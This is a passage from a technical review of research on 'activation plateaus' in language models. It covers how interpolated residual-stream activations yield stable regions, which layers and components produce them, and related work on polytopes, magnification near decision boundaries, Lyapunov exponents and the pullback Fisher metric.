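To see how common the pattern is beyond six hand-written pairs in one small model, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from a collection of English books and ran them through five models: Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and OLMo with 1 and 7 billion. They took the median of the 1,000 relative curves at each value of $\alpha$, and the median of each curve's steepest slope. By both measures, the curves were sharper in larger models.

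OLMo's developers also released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Before training, when the weights were random, the curves were close to straight. They became steeper as the model processed more text, and this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

The untrained models serve as a control. They have the same layers and normalization as the trained ones, but the same kind of interpolation produced no jump in them, so the jump must come from something the weights acquire in training. The effect of size is less certain, because the evidence comes from two models in one family and three in the other, and larger models also tend to be deeper. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32, so twice as many layers act on the patched activation in the larger model. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so depth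 doesn't confound the comparison between them.

Janiak and colleagues name two possible causes of a rising median. The boundaries between existing regions may become sharper, or new regions may appear, so that more pairs have a boundary between them. For example, if every pair has a steepest slope of either 1 or 10, and the share of steep pairs grows from 40% to 60%, the median rises from 1 to 10 even though no existing boundary has changed. They also consider a third cause, that the jumps were once scattered along the path and later gathered in one place. This would make the mean of the curves steeper, but it is less of a problem for the median. If the curves have the same shape and differ only in where they jump, the median curve is the one whose jump lies in the middle, so its steepness doesn't depend on how scattered the jumps are.

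In the larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts shrank. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, "mist" and "dust" might share a region in a small model but have separate ones in a large model, which would suggest that new regions appear in larger models. Regions would also correspond to fairly specific predictions, and broad similarity of meaning would matter less as models grow.

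### Slices through the residual stream

To look at the regions more directly, the researchers extended the line to a plane. They took the activations $A$, $B$ and $C$ of three prompts in OLMo-7B and constructed a grid of points

$$X = A + \alpha(B-A) + \beta(C-P)$$

where $P$ is the point closest to $C$ on the line through $A$ and $B$. The second direction is therefore perpendicular to the first. Both coefficients run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the grid covers the triangle between the three activations and some space around it.

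To colour each point, the researchers patch $X$ into the first prompt and measure how far the output is from that prompt's original output. They divide this distance by the largest such distance on the grid and subtract the result from 1 to get the amount of red. The second and third prompts give the amounts of green and blue in the same way. A pure red point leaves the first prompt's output unchanged but changes the other two outputs as much as any point on the grid does.

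They drew such slices for the untrained model and for checkpoints after 50, 251, 796 and 2,750 billion tokens of training. The untrained model gives a smooth gradient of colours. As training proceeds, areas of solid colour form around the three activations, and the transitions between them narrow. In some slices, an existing region also seems to split in two. Both suggested causes may therefore contribute to the rising medians, though the researchers saw the splits in a few pictures and didn't count them.

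Each checkpoint has its own colour scale, so the same shade can stand for a small change in one picture and a large one in another. Each point also combines three runs with three different contexts, so the picture isn't a map of a single function. The plane is only a tiny part of a space with 4,096 dimensions, and two areas that look separate on it might be connected by a route outside it. Similarly, a jump in a one-dimensional curve shows that the straight path between two activations crosses a sensitive zone, but other paths might avoid it.

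### Polytopes

Earlier research had divided a network's space into a different kind of region, called a polytope. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) explains polytopes for a plain stack of MLP layers with ReLU. Each neuron in the first layer is off on one side of a hyperplane, and its output grows linearly on the other. Two such neurons usually cut a plane into four pieces. Neurons in later layers cut the pieces further, along boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. Within each resulting piece, no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network computes one linear formula, $x \mapsto Wx + b$. Each of these pieces is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and is identified by which neurons are on.

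The response within a polytope is linear but can be steep, so a polytope need not be a stable region, where the response is small but not necessarily linear. For example, the rounding function that Hänni and colleagues use for error correction has two flat polytopes, which are stable regions, and a steep polytope that forms the boundary between them. The stable regions and polytopes in this example are about the same size, so whether stable regions are larger than polytopes in a real model is an empirical question.

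A network with $n$ ReLU neurons could have up to $2^n$ polytopes, one for each pattern of active neurons. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that a line through the input space of a randomly initialized network crosses far fewer, on average a number proportional to $n$. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) adds that this average doesn't depend on how many layers the neurons are spread over. Each neuron contributes a roughly constant number of crossings, because its input rarely passes its threshold many times along one line.

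The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by $n$, the number of neurons in the network. In small networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained to recognize handwritten digits, this distance was between about $0.4/n$ and $1.5/n$, so the nearest boundary tends to be closer in networks with more neurons.

Training changed these numbers very little. The number of pieces along a line dipped early and then recovered, staying close to the number of neurons throughout. By contrast, the untrained language models showed no sign of stable regions, which became clearer with training. The comparison is loose, because one result is about the input space of small image networks and the other is about the internal activations of language models. But it suggests that the jumps don't come merely from having many neurons that can switch.

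### Are stable regions larger than polytopes?

Modern language models don't have exact polytopes, because attention and normalization aren't piecewise linear, and neither is the smooth relative of ReLU used in Qwen2's MLP blocks. Black and colleagues propose "soft" polytopes for such cases. Each MLP neuron in Qwen2 has a gate, a number whose sign roughly determines whether the neuron is on, so a change of sign is the nearest equivalent to crossing a polytope boundary.

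Janiak and colleagues compared the signs of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at the two ends of the interpolation. Hundreds or thousands of gates had different signs, while the response curves typically showed one jump. The researchers concluded that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. They call the number of gates that differed a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, since it leaves out all other layers, as well as gates that switch and later switch back.

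The published count doesn't show where on the path the gates switch, so it doesn't establish that one stable region contains many polytopes. If the residual stream changes abruptly at the boundary of a stable region, so does the input to the last layer, and most of that layer's gates could switch there. Many polytopes would then be packed into the boundary, with perhaps only a few in the flat parts. To test the conclusion, one would have to count the gates that switch while the output stays nearly constant. The conclusion is plausible because the layers after the patch have about 112,000 gates between them, and some almost certainly switch in the flat parts. Later experiments looked at what the MLP neurons do near a boundary.

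Black and colleagues had already found a link between polytopes and meaning in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They measured the density of polytope boundaries between two images by counting the neurons that were on for only one of them, then dividing by the distance between the two activations. The density was slightly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

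They also argue that neighbouring polytopes apply similar formulas, because only one neuron differs between them, and that a group of neighbours may therefore be a more meaningful unit than a single polytope. A stable region could be such a group. But similar formulas can all be steep and give very different outputs, so something else must keep the output from changing much across the whole group.

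### Gemma and paths of constant length

Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but don't give the data. They call Gemma, a family of open models from Google, "a notable exception", but don't identify the version or describe how its curves looked.

In 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, but their method differed from that of Janiak and colleagues. They rotated the activation at constant length instead of moving it along a straight line. They also measured the response at the second-to-last layer instead of after the last one, which they say behaves atypically. Either difference, or the particular version of Gemma, could explain the exception. Running both methods on the same Gemma model would narrow down the cause. For now, Gemma isn't good evidence that some model families lack plateaus.

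Finlayson and colleagues looked for boundaries between pairs of activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, using circles through the two activations' directions. They found a peak in sensitivity between natural activations, but not between synthetic activations with similar statistics. Every point on a circle has the same length, so the peak can't be caused by activations getting shorter, as they do along a straight path. They also found separate basins along directions between languages.

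## Which parts of the network produce the plateaus

Every experiment so far has treated the layers between the patched activation and the output as a single unit. *Activation plateaus*, which Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim posted on LessWrong on 17 October 2025, examines what happens within those layers. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They gradually changed one prompt's last-token activation into the other's and recorded the relative distance, which runs from 0 at the first prompt's output to 1 at the second's. Their plots show an example with plateaus next to one whose curve is fairly straight.

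### More layers, sharper boundaries

Shinkle and Heimersheim first interpolated near the start of the model and measured the relative distance at each later layer. Every additional layer flattened the plateaus and steepened the boundary between them. They then measured only at the last layer and moved the interpolation to later layers, which weakened the plateaus.

Both experiments change how many layers the altered activation passes through and, at the same time, which layers those are. To separate the two effects, Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the number of layers fixed and moved the stretch of layers later in the model. Longer stretches gave sharper plateaus. Stretches of the same length had a weaker effect late in the model, but plateaus still formed there. All the layers therefore seem to contribute to the plateaus, the early ones more strongly.

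This would explain why Janiak and colleagues got smoother curves when they patched Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer instead of the first, which left fewer layers to sharpen the boundary. It also makes it more likely that OLMo-7B's greater depth is part of the reason its boundaries are sharper than OLMo-1B's.

The gradual sharpening looks different from the error correction that Hänni and colleagues designed, in which a single layer removes any error of less than a third. A real model might still contain such layers. If each layer corrected only some of the features, the total distance would shrink gradually even though each feature was corrected in a single layer. Relative distance combines all the features into one number, so it could look the same whether each feature was corrected in one layer or gradually over several.

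Finlayson and colleagues also found that the number of layers matters in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they sent circles of activations through a single layer, sensitivity did not differ significantly between natural and synthetic activations. It did differ when they used several layers and circles that passed through pairs of activations. Because they changed the circles and the number of layers together, this is weaker evidence for accumulation than the experiments on GPT-2 Large.

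### Freezing attention or the MLPs

To find out whether attention or the MLPs produce the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim averaged each attention block's output over all the interpolation steps, then repeated the interpolation with the outputs fixed at these averages. They did the same for the MLP blocks.

Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Variation in the MLP outputs along the path is therefore necessary for the plateaus, and nearly sufficient to produce them even when attention is frozen.

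With the MLPs frozen, the residual stream at the last token is the sum of the patched vector, a set of constants and the attention outputs. The patched vector moves smoothly from one prompt's activation to the other's, so we would expect a curve without plateaus if attention added little variation.

This result is harder to interpret because the frozen MLP outputs are averages. If the boundary lies halfway along the path, the average is a roughly equal mix of the outputs for the two prompts. Neither prompt produces this mix, so the attention blocks receive an unusual input, and they might respond more sharply to a normal one. Freezing the MLPs at their values for the first prompt would help check this. Freezing the attention blocks instead has a similar flaw, but the plateaus survived in that experiment.

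Attention could produce plateaus in principle. An attention head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which gives weights close to 0 and 1 when the scores are far apart. Suppose a head attends to two earlier tokens, and the interpolation lowers the first token's score from 10 to 0 while raising the second's from 0 to 10. The weight on the second token is 0.02 after 30% of the path, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.98 after 70%. The head's output is a weighted average, so it stays near the first token's contribution and then switches to the second's around the midpoint.

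In a comment under the post, Shinkle constructed a case of this kind. He chose two residual stream vectors, each of which would make a head attend to a different token, and interpolating between them gave an attention output with clear plateaus. GPT-2 Large evidently didn't rely on this for the prompts in the experiments. But in a prompt as short as "The house was big", a head has only a few positions to attend to. The researchers also changed only the last token. A change to an earlier token could have reached the last position only through attention, so attention might have played a larger role.

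Finlayson and colleagues also found some evidence, in longer texts and larger models, that error correction comes mainly from the MLPs. In some experiments they removed the context and left only the current token and a beginning-of-text marker, so attention had almost nothing to select. The length of the stream still grew in a characteristic way around natural activations, and the pattern was similar with the context in place. Attention to the context is therefore an unlikely cause of that pattern, though length is a different measure from relative distance.

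### A version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In GPT-2, each MLP block begins with LayerNorm, so freezing the whole block doesn't show whether the plateaus come from the normalization or from the neurons after it. Normalization could plausibly produce them because it divides by the standard deviation, which gives a small change a larger effect where the residual stream has a smaller norm. If the norm is 20% smaller at some point on the path, the same small change has a 25% larger effect after division.

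In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) released a version of GPT-2 Large that can be used to test this. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, so that each LayerNorm performs only linear operations. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they removed the normalizations one at a time over 600 steps of further training. On held-out web text, the resulting model had a prediction loss of 2.638, against 2.624 for a copy with LayerNorm that received the same extra training.

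Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their interpolation in this model and got almost the same curves, with slightly less sharp plateaus, so LayerNorm isn't necessary for plateaus. It may still contribute to plateaus in the ordinary model. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the ordinary model's stream becomes shorter around the boundary, which makes the LayerNorm operation more sensitive there. They suggest that the modified model's plateaus are slightly weaker because the extra training was too short to restore the full sharpness, but the loss of a small contribution from LayerNorm could also explain the difference.

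The modified model also began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, which was trained with LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues warn that its internals resemble the original's but aren't identical. During the extra training, they penalized differences in standard deviation between token positions, which encouraged the model to keep the residual stream's scale uniform without LayerNorm. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start might develop plateaus differently, or not at all.

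### Sensitive neurons at the boundary

With attention and LayerNorm largely ruled out, the nonlinearity inside the MLPs is the main candidate. Shinkle and Heimersheim examined it by computing the Frobenius norm of each MLP's Jacobian, a measure of average sensitivity in all directions, at every interpolation step. In the example with plateaus, the norm peaked near the boundary, as did the distance that activations in later layers moved from one step to the next. The peak was wide in early layers and narrow in late ones.

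For an MLP with ReLU neurons, the Jacobian has a simple form:

$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{on}} w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}})^{\top}$$

Here $w_i^{\text{in}}$ is the vector of weights neuron $i$ uses to read from the stream, and $w_i^{\text{out}}$ is the vector it uses to write back. Neurons that are off contribute nothing, so the sensitivity can rise only if other neurons switch on, or if neurons that were cancelling part of the response switch off. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that researchers could use this to calculate which neurons would have to switch to change the sensitivity most, and so predict where the boundaries lie. The formula holds only approximately for GPT-2, which uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU.

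They also counted switches directly, treating a neuron as on if its output was above zero. They divided the number of neurons that switched between one step and the next by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This correction is needed because the input moves farthest at the boundary, so it would cross more thresholds there even if they were evenly spaced. After the correction, the density of switches still peaked moderately at the boundary. The peak was fairly consistent across layers and absent from the example without plateaus.

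This peak isn't fully independent of the one in the Jacobian. In a ReLU network, the slope can't change unless neurons switch, so a spike in sensitivity requires switches on the way up and again on the way down. The count also helps compare stable regions with polytopes. Janiak and colleagues found that many neurons switched between the two ends of a path, but did not locate the switches along it. In GPT-2 Large, both the density of switches and the distance moved are highest at the boundary, so a disproportionate share of the switching happens there.

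### How weak effects compound

Shinkle and Heimersheim argue that the layers' sensitivities roughly multiply. If every MLP is somewhat more sensitive at the same place on the path, a long stack of them can turn a gentle curve into a steep one. They illustrate this with a stack of identical layers, each applying a shallow S-shaped curve.

A simple function shows the arithmetic. It is an illustration and doesn't come from measurements of GPT-2. Let $x$ be the position between the two prompts, from 0 to 1, and let every layer apply

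$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

This curve leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and pulls every other point towards the nearer end. Its slope at the midpoint is only 1.5, but by the chain rule the slopes of successive layers multiply, so ten layers together have a slope of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, at the midpoint. A point that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.028 after one layer and to 0.002 after two.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers |
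|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.466 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.925 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.803 | 1.000 |

After one layer, the curve looks nearly straight. After ten layers, almost all of the change happens between 0.49 and 0.51.

The same example explains why the peak in sensitivity gets narrower in later layers. Every layer applies the same function, which stretches distances where its slope is above 1, between 0.21 and 0.79. In the first layer, 58% of the interpolation path lies in that range. By the tenth, most points have moved close to one end, and points from less than 2% of the starting positions are still in that range.

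Slopes multiply like this only if the steep parts of successive layers coincide. If the second layer were steep around 0.1 and flat around 0.5, it would undo much of the stretching that the first layer does at the midpoint. Shinkle and Heimersheim's measurements suggest that the steep parts do coincide, because the MLPs' sensitivity peaks at about the same interpolation step in different layers. But in late layers this agreement is partly automatic. Once the points have gathered at the two ends, only the few steps around the boundary cover the space in between, so a late layer's steep part will appear at one of those steps wherever it is. The agreement is more informative in early layers, where the steps are still spread out.

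The illustration also differs from GPT-2 in that its function pulls points together near the ends, where its slope is below 1. A low MLP Jacobian doesn't do this by itself, because the residual stream carries a small change forward at its original size even when the MLP barely responds to it. A plateau can still appear in the relative distance if the layers push the two prompts' activations apart. Suppose these are 10 units apart, and a point between them lies 1 unit from the first, so its relative distance is 0.1. If later layers move the two prompts' activations to 100 units apart but keep the point 1 unit from the first, its relative distance falls to 0.01, and the curve looks flatter even though no distance has shrunk.

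The measurements of relative distance and MLP sensitivity fit both accounts. Only the first would be error correction in the sense that the theory of superposition requires, where layers remove noise rather than make it relatively smaller by enlarging the rest of the activation. Comparing the size of a small deviation before and after each layer, along the deviation's own direction, could show which account is right.

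### Image classifiers stretch space between classes

Shinkle and Heimersheim link the peak in sensitivity to earlier research on image classifiers, where a boundary is defined as the place where the network's predicted class changes. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, tested whether training stretches the space around such boundaries. Their preprint appeared in workshop proceedings in 2026 as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*

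They measured how much a network enlarges a small patch of its input space. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer, the magnification is

$$\sqrt{\det(J^{\top}J)}$$

For example, a layer that doubles lengths in one direction and triples them in another enlarges areas sixfold. Its Frobenius norm is about 3.6, and would stay large even if the layer flattened one direction completely, which would reduce areas to zero.

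Zavatone-Veth and colleagues first trained small networks to separate points on either side of a wavy line. Before training, the magnification had no clear relation to the line, but by the end it was largest along it. In a network with three hidden layers, every hidden layer showed this pattern, and the contrast between high and low magnification was greater in deeper layers.

They then trained ResNet-34, an image network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 92% of test images correctly. When they blended one photograph into another, such as a horse into a frog, the magnification was highest near the point where the predicted class changed. The contrast between this point and the rest of the path was weakest after the first of the network's four blocks and strongest after the last, much as the plateaus in GPT-2 Large sharpen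 with each layer.

In ResNet-34, at least, the magnification seems to follow the network's own decisions. A peak between two classes might instead mean that the network is more sensitive to unfamiliar images, since an equal blend of a horse and a frog doesn't look like any photograph in the training set. Shinkle and Heimersheim raise the same possibility for language models, where a boundary might mark the point at which activations stop resembling those from real text. But Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also blended three correctly classified images from the same class, and the magnification didn't rise between them, although these blends should look unnatural too. It did rise at boundaries where the network's classification was wrong.

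Language models don't sort text into a fixed list of classes, so it matters whether stretching depends on labels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tried two methods that train image networks without labels, Barlow Twins and SimCLR. They again found stretching with Barlow Twins, near the boundaries of a simple classifier trained afterwards on the network's features. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, and suspect this is because it normalizes the features, which makes straight-line distances less meaningful. The Barlow Twins result is also somewhat circular, because a classifier trained on the features tends to change its prediction where the features change fastest.

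These results all concern changes to pixels, and the researchers studied only toy problems and thin slices through the space of images. The results show that training can produce stretching that grows with depth, even without attention or text, but they don't establish that GPT-2's boundaries separate anything like classes.

### Plateaus in residual image networks

A more direct comparison would run the interpolation experiment itself on image networks. Nonaka (2026) proposes this for an undergraduate thesis in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*. The plan covers residual image networks, vision transformers and plain fully connected networks, with several datasets and training methods. The proposal, dated 29 January 2026, reports no measurements.

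Nonaka also gives a formal definition of a plateau, which earlier research lacked. For a network $f$, an activation $a$ and a tolerance $r$, the plateau $P_r(a)$ contains the activations that can be reached from $a$ while the output stays within $r$ of $f(a)$. In the illustration with $f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the plateau around 0 extends to 0.196 for one layer and to 0.491 for ten.

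Nonaka uses continuity to explain why more layers might enlarge a plateau. The first layer maps some small ball around any activation into another small ball, the next layer maps that into a third, and so on until the output lies within the tolerance. Continuity guarantees that the first ball exists, but not that it is large. If each of ten layers doubled all distances, an output tolerance of 0.1 would give a plateau with a radius of about 0.0001. Nonaka notes that the argument applies equally to untrained networks and plans to follow the plateaus through training. The untrained OLMo models had almost straight response curves, which suggests that training is essential to producing the plateaus.

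The planned tests on fully connected networks would show whether plateaus need residual connections. Nonaka expects that they don't, and the small networks of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues support that guess because they stretched space near their boundaries without residual connections. Nonaka also wants to test networks trained with SimCLR, in which Zavatone-Veth and colleagues saw no clear stretching. If these networks have clear plateaus, plateaus and magnification would be less closely related than Shinkle and Heimersheim suppose.

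## Treating the layers as a dynamical system

In the example with $f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, every layer pulled each point a little closer to 0 or 1. This is a dynamical system, which consists of a state and a rule for updating it over time. A language model is also a dynamical system if we treat depth as time. The state is the activation, each layer updates it once, and each prompt produces a path from the embedding to the last layer. Activation plateaus may exist because the layers pull a displaced activation back towards its path.

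### Fixed points, attractors and Lyapunov exponents

A fixed point of a rule $F$ is a state $x^*$ that the rule leaves unchanged, so $F(x^*) = x^*$. It is an attractor if nearby states converge to it under repeated application of $F$. In the example, 0, 0.5 and 1 are fixed points, but only 0 and 1 are attractors, because a small deviation from 0.5 grows by half at every step.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two nearby states separate. If they start $\|\delta_0\|$ apart and are $\|\delta_n\|$ apart after $n$ steps, the average rate is

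$$\lambda_n = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{\|\delta_n\|}{\|\delta_0\|}$$

The states separate if the rate is positive and converge if it is negative. In the example, the rate near 0.5 is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Strictly, the Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as the initial separation approaches zero and the number of steps approaches infinity. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which analyses a method for reading a model's intermediate layers, also defines the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which uses a finite number of steps.

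Only the finite version applies to language models, which have just a few dozen layers. Each layer also has its own weights, so layer 6 will usually change a vector that layer 5 leaves alone, and the stack as a whole may have no fixed points. An exponent for the stack averages over these different layers, so it can hide the fact that one layer strongly expands differences and another shrinks them again.

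Dynamical-systems terms fit better when a network applies one layer repeatedly. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) describes such a language model with 96 million parameters. The model's largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.196, which means that the distance between nearby states grew by about 22% per step.

Time can also mean the sequence of generated tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos, including diverging trajectories, in models that write out their reasoning. This is consistent with plateaus because a small perturbation may have no effect on the text until it changes one token, and every later token then depends on that change.

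### Growing separations in a growing stream

Suppose two activations move eight times as far apart over 20 layers. The exponent is $(\ln 8)/20$, or about 0.10 per layer, which suggests that the network amplifies differences. But if the norms of both activations also grow eightfold, the separation is still the same fraction of their length. Subtracting the growth of the norm gives a relative exponent,

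$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{\|\delta_n\|}{\|\delta_0\|} - \ln\frac{\|h_n\|}{\|h_0\|}\right]$$

which is zero in this case. Two researchers could therefore study the same activations and disagree about whether the layers expand differences, simply because they treat the norm differently.

The norm does grow in practice. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that it grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, while the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks seem to grow more slowly. This makes it harder for later layers to change the stream's direction.

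The relative exponent is closer to what the blocks receive, because each block normalizes its input. Liang (2026), in *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, works out the derivative of RMSNorm. A small deviation at right angles to the activation $h$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A deviation along $h$ almost disappears. If the norm grows eightfold, the sideways factor falls to an eighth, which cancels the eightfold growth of the separation.

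*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports exponents with this correction for Pythia models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each exponent measures how much a layer stretches its most sensitive direction beyond the growth of the norm, with all the positions in a 16-token context treated as one state. In the untrained models, the exponents fell with depth, from 1.20 to 0.53 in the smaller model and from 1.19 to 0.39 in the larger. If these are natural logarithms, the first layer stretched its most sensitive direction by a factor of about 3.3 and the last by 1.5 to 1.7. During training, the average over depth settled early, but the values for individual layers kept changing.

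These figures describe the worst case. A layer can triple deviations in one direction and shrink those in thousands of others, so positive values are compatible with plateaus under random perturbations. The models and the set of prompts were also small.

Liang's larger aim is to describe the whole transformer with continuous equations and derive limits on its stability. The transformer may be near marginal stability, where the relative exponent is close to zero and deviations neither grow nor shrink much. The limit on normalization is that RMSNorm can magnify a deviation by at most $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$, which is about 20,000 for $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. This rules out infinite sensitivity but is too loose to establish near-marginal stability.

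Liang ran six experiments on models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters. One confirmed to machine precision how a stability limit scales, which mainly checks the algebra. In another, imposing an algebraic constraint on a trained network made it unstable, although networks trained under the constraint from the start were stable. Neither result shows that small deviations keep their relative size from layer to layer, so near-marginal stability remains a prediction.

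### Moving Llama's activations off their path

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested more directly whether layers pull activations back. They ran 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's residual stream before each attention block and each MLP block, which gave 64 vectors per sample. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to plot each sample's path through the layers in a few dimensions.

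They moved ("teleported") the activation at several layers to other points in this reduced space and followed it through the next 12 blocks. Activations displaced at the first layer or at layer 7 moved back towards their original positions. Activations displaced at later layers also moved systematically, but not towards their original positions.

The return in early layers agrees with the finding in GPT-2 Large that early layers contribute most to the plateaus. The longer version of the study, also titled *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), describes the self-correction as strongest in the lower layers, where successive vectors have the lowest cosine similarity. But an activation can return to its place in a few dimensions and remain displaced in the other 4,000 or so. Fernando and Guitchounts had also expected displaced activations to return to the average path of all the samples. Error correction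 requires each activation to return to its own path, because drawing every activation to the average would erase the differences between texts. The researchers call the result preliminary.

In later work, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the layers' Jacobians in three language models. Early layers mostly rotate deviations and have strongly non-normal Jacobians, which means that the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. Late layers have nearly symmetric ones. Non-normality matters because it can make a deviation grow for many steps even if every eigenvalue is below 1. For example, the matrix

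$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, so repeated application eventually shrinks everything. But it turns the vector $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$, and the length doesn't fall below 1 until the eighth application. In a network with 32 layers, such temporary growth could matter more than the eventual decay.

Together, the layers also channel perturbations into a small fraction of the stream's effective dimensions, and training produces this bottleneck. A random perturbation would then lose most of its components before the output, which could explain part of the plateau.

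### Prompts that end up closer together

Some researchers have looked for attractors without perturbing anything. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a prompt, scaled the results to length one, and computed a convergence index at each layer:

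$$CI(l) = D_{\text{between}}(l) - D_{\text{within}}(l)$$

The first term is the average distance from prompts in one category, such as animals, to prompts outside it. The second is the average distance between prompts in the same category. The index was near zero in early layers and peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With random category labels, the peaks were only 0.02 or 0.03, so the activations become grouped by meaning.

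Pandey and colleagues interpret this as convergence into "attractor-like basins". But the index can rise without any two prompts coming closer together. For example, if the distance within a category stays at 0.3 while the distance between categories grows from 0.3 to 0.8, the index rises from 0 to 0.5 only because the categories have moved apart.

They also measured how sharply each path turns between one layer and the next. Paths turned by 0.71 to 0.83 radians on average for prompts that called for several steps of reasoning, and by 0.27 to 0.31 for simple rewordings. For ambiguous words such as "bank", they report that the activations for the two meanings ended up about five times as far apart as they began. However, a figure caption for that experiment refers to "mock data", so the result needs confirmation. The study is observational, as they acknowledge, so it can't show whether a displaced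 activation would return.

### The pullback Fisher metric

A deviation can grow and still leave the prediction unchanged if it points in a direction that later layers ignore. Calculus gives a measure of distance that takes this into account, at least for small perturbations. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of all the remaining layers together, so that a small perturbation $\delta$ moves the final vector by about $J\delta$. Then

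$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J$$

The Fisher information matrix $H$ is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix, with each row weighted by the probability of its token. $G$ is called the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a distance between predictions back to an earlier layer.

If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, a perturbation that shifts the difference between their logits by $\Delta$ produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\Delta^2$. For a shift of 0.5, the divergence is 0.031 if the tokens are equally likely, but only 0.001 if one has a probability of 99%. A confident prediction can therefore flatten a KL curve even when the layers haven't suppressed the perturbation.

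In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) tested the approximation in ten open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They added random perturbations of several sizes to intermediate activations and compared the actual KL divergence with the value given by the formula. The formula predicted the divergence well for moderate perturbations, where the change was large enough to measure reliably.

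They then compared perturbations of equal length along the directions with the largest effects according to $G$ and along directions perpendicular to those. The first kind had effects orders of magnitude larger at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the output. This comparison is partly circular, because the directions were chosen using $G$, but it does provide evidence that the local formula still describes perturbations of measurable size.

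To count the sensitive directions, Mudarisov and colleagues computed an effective rank from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the rank is 10. The measured ranks grew with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions. This fits the bottleneck that Fernando and Guitchounts describe, since an activation near the output has fewer layers after it to narrow a perturbation.

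Mudarisov and colleagues also used the metric when training compressed models to imitate the originals, penalizing errors more heavily in sensitive directions. This helped in 9 of 14 comparisons with one training objective and 10 of 14 with another, but made results worse on average with a third.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses $G$ for steering. Let $q$ be the direction along which the score for a concept rises fastest. Among all small perturbations that raise the score by the same amount, the one that changes the prediction least points along $G^{-1}q$, or its closest equivalent if $G$ has no inverse. Suppose $G$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and $q = (1, 1)$. According to the quadratic formula, raising the score by 1 along $q$ gives a KL divergence of 12.6, while the best perturbation, about $(0.01, 0.99)$, gives 0.5.

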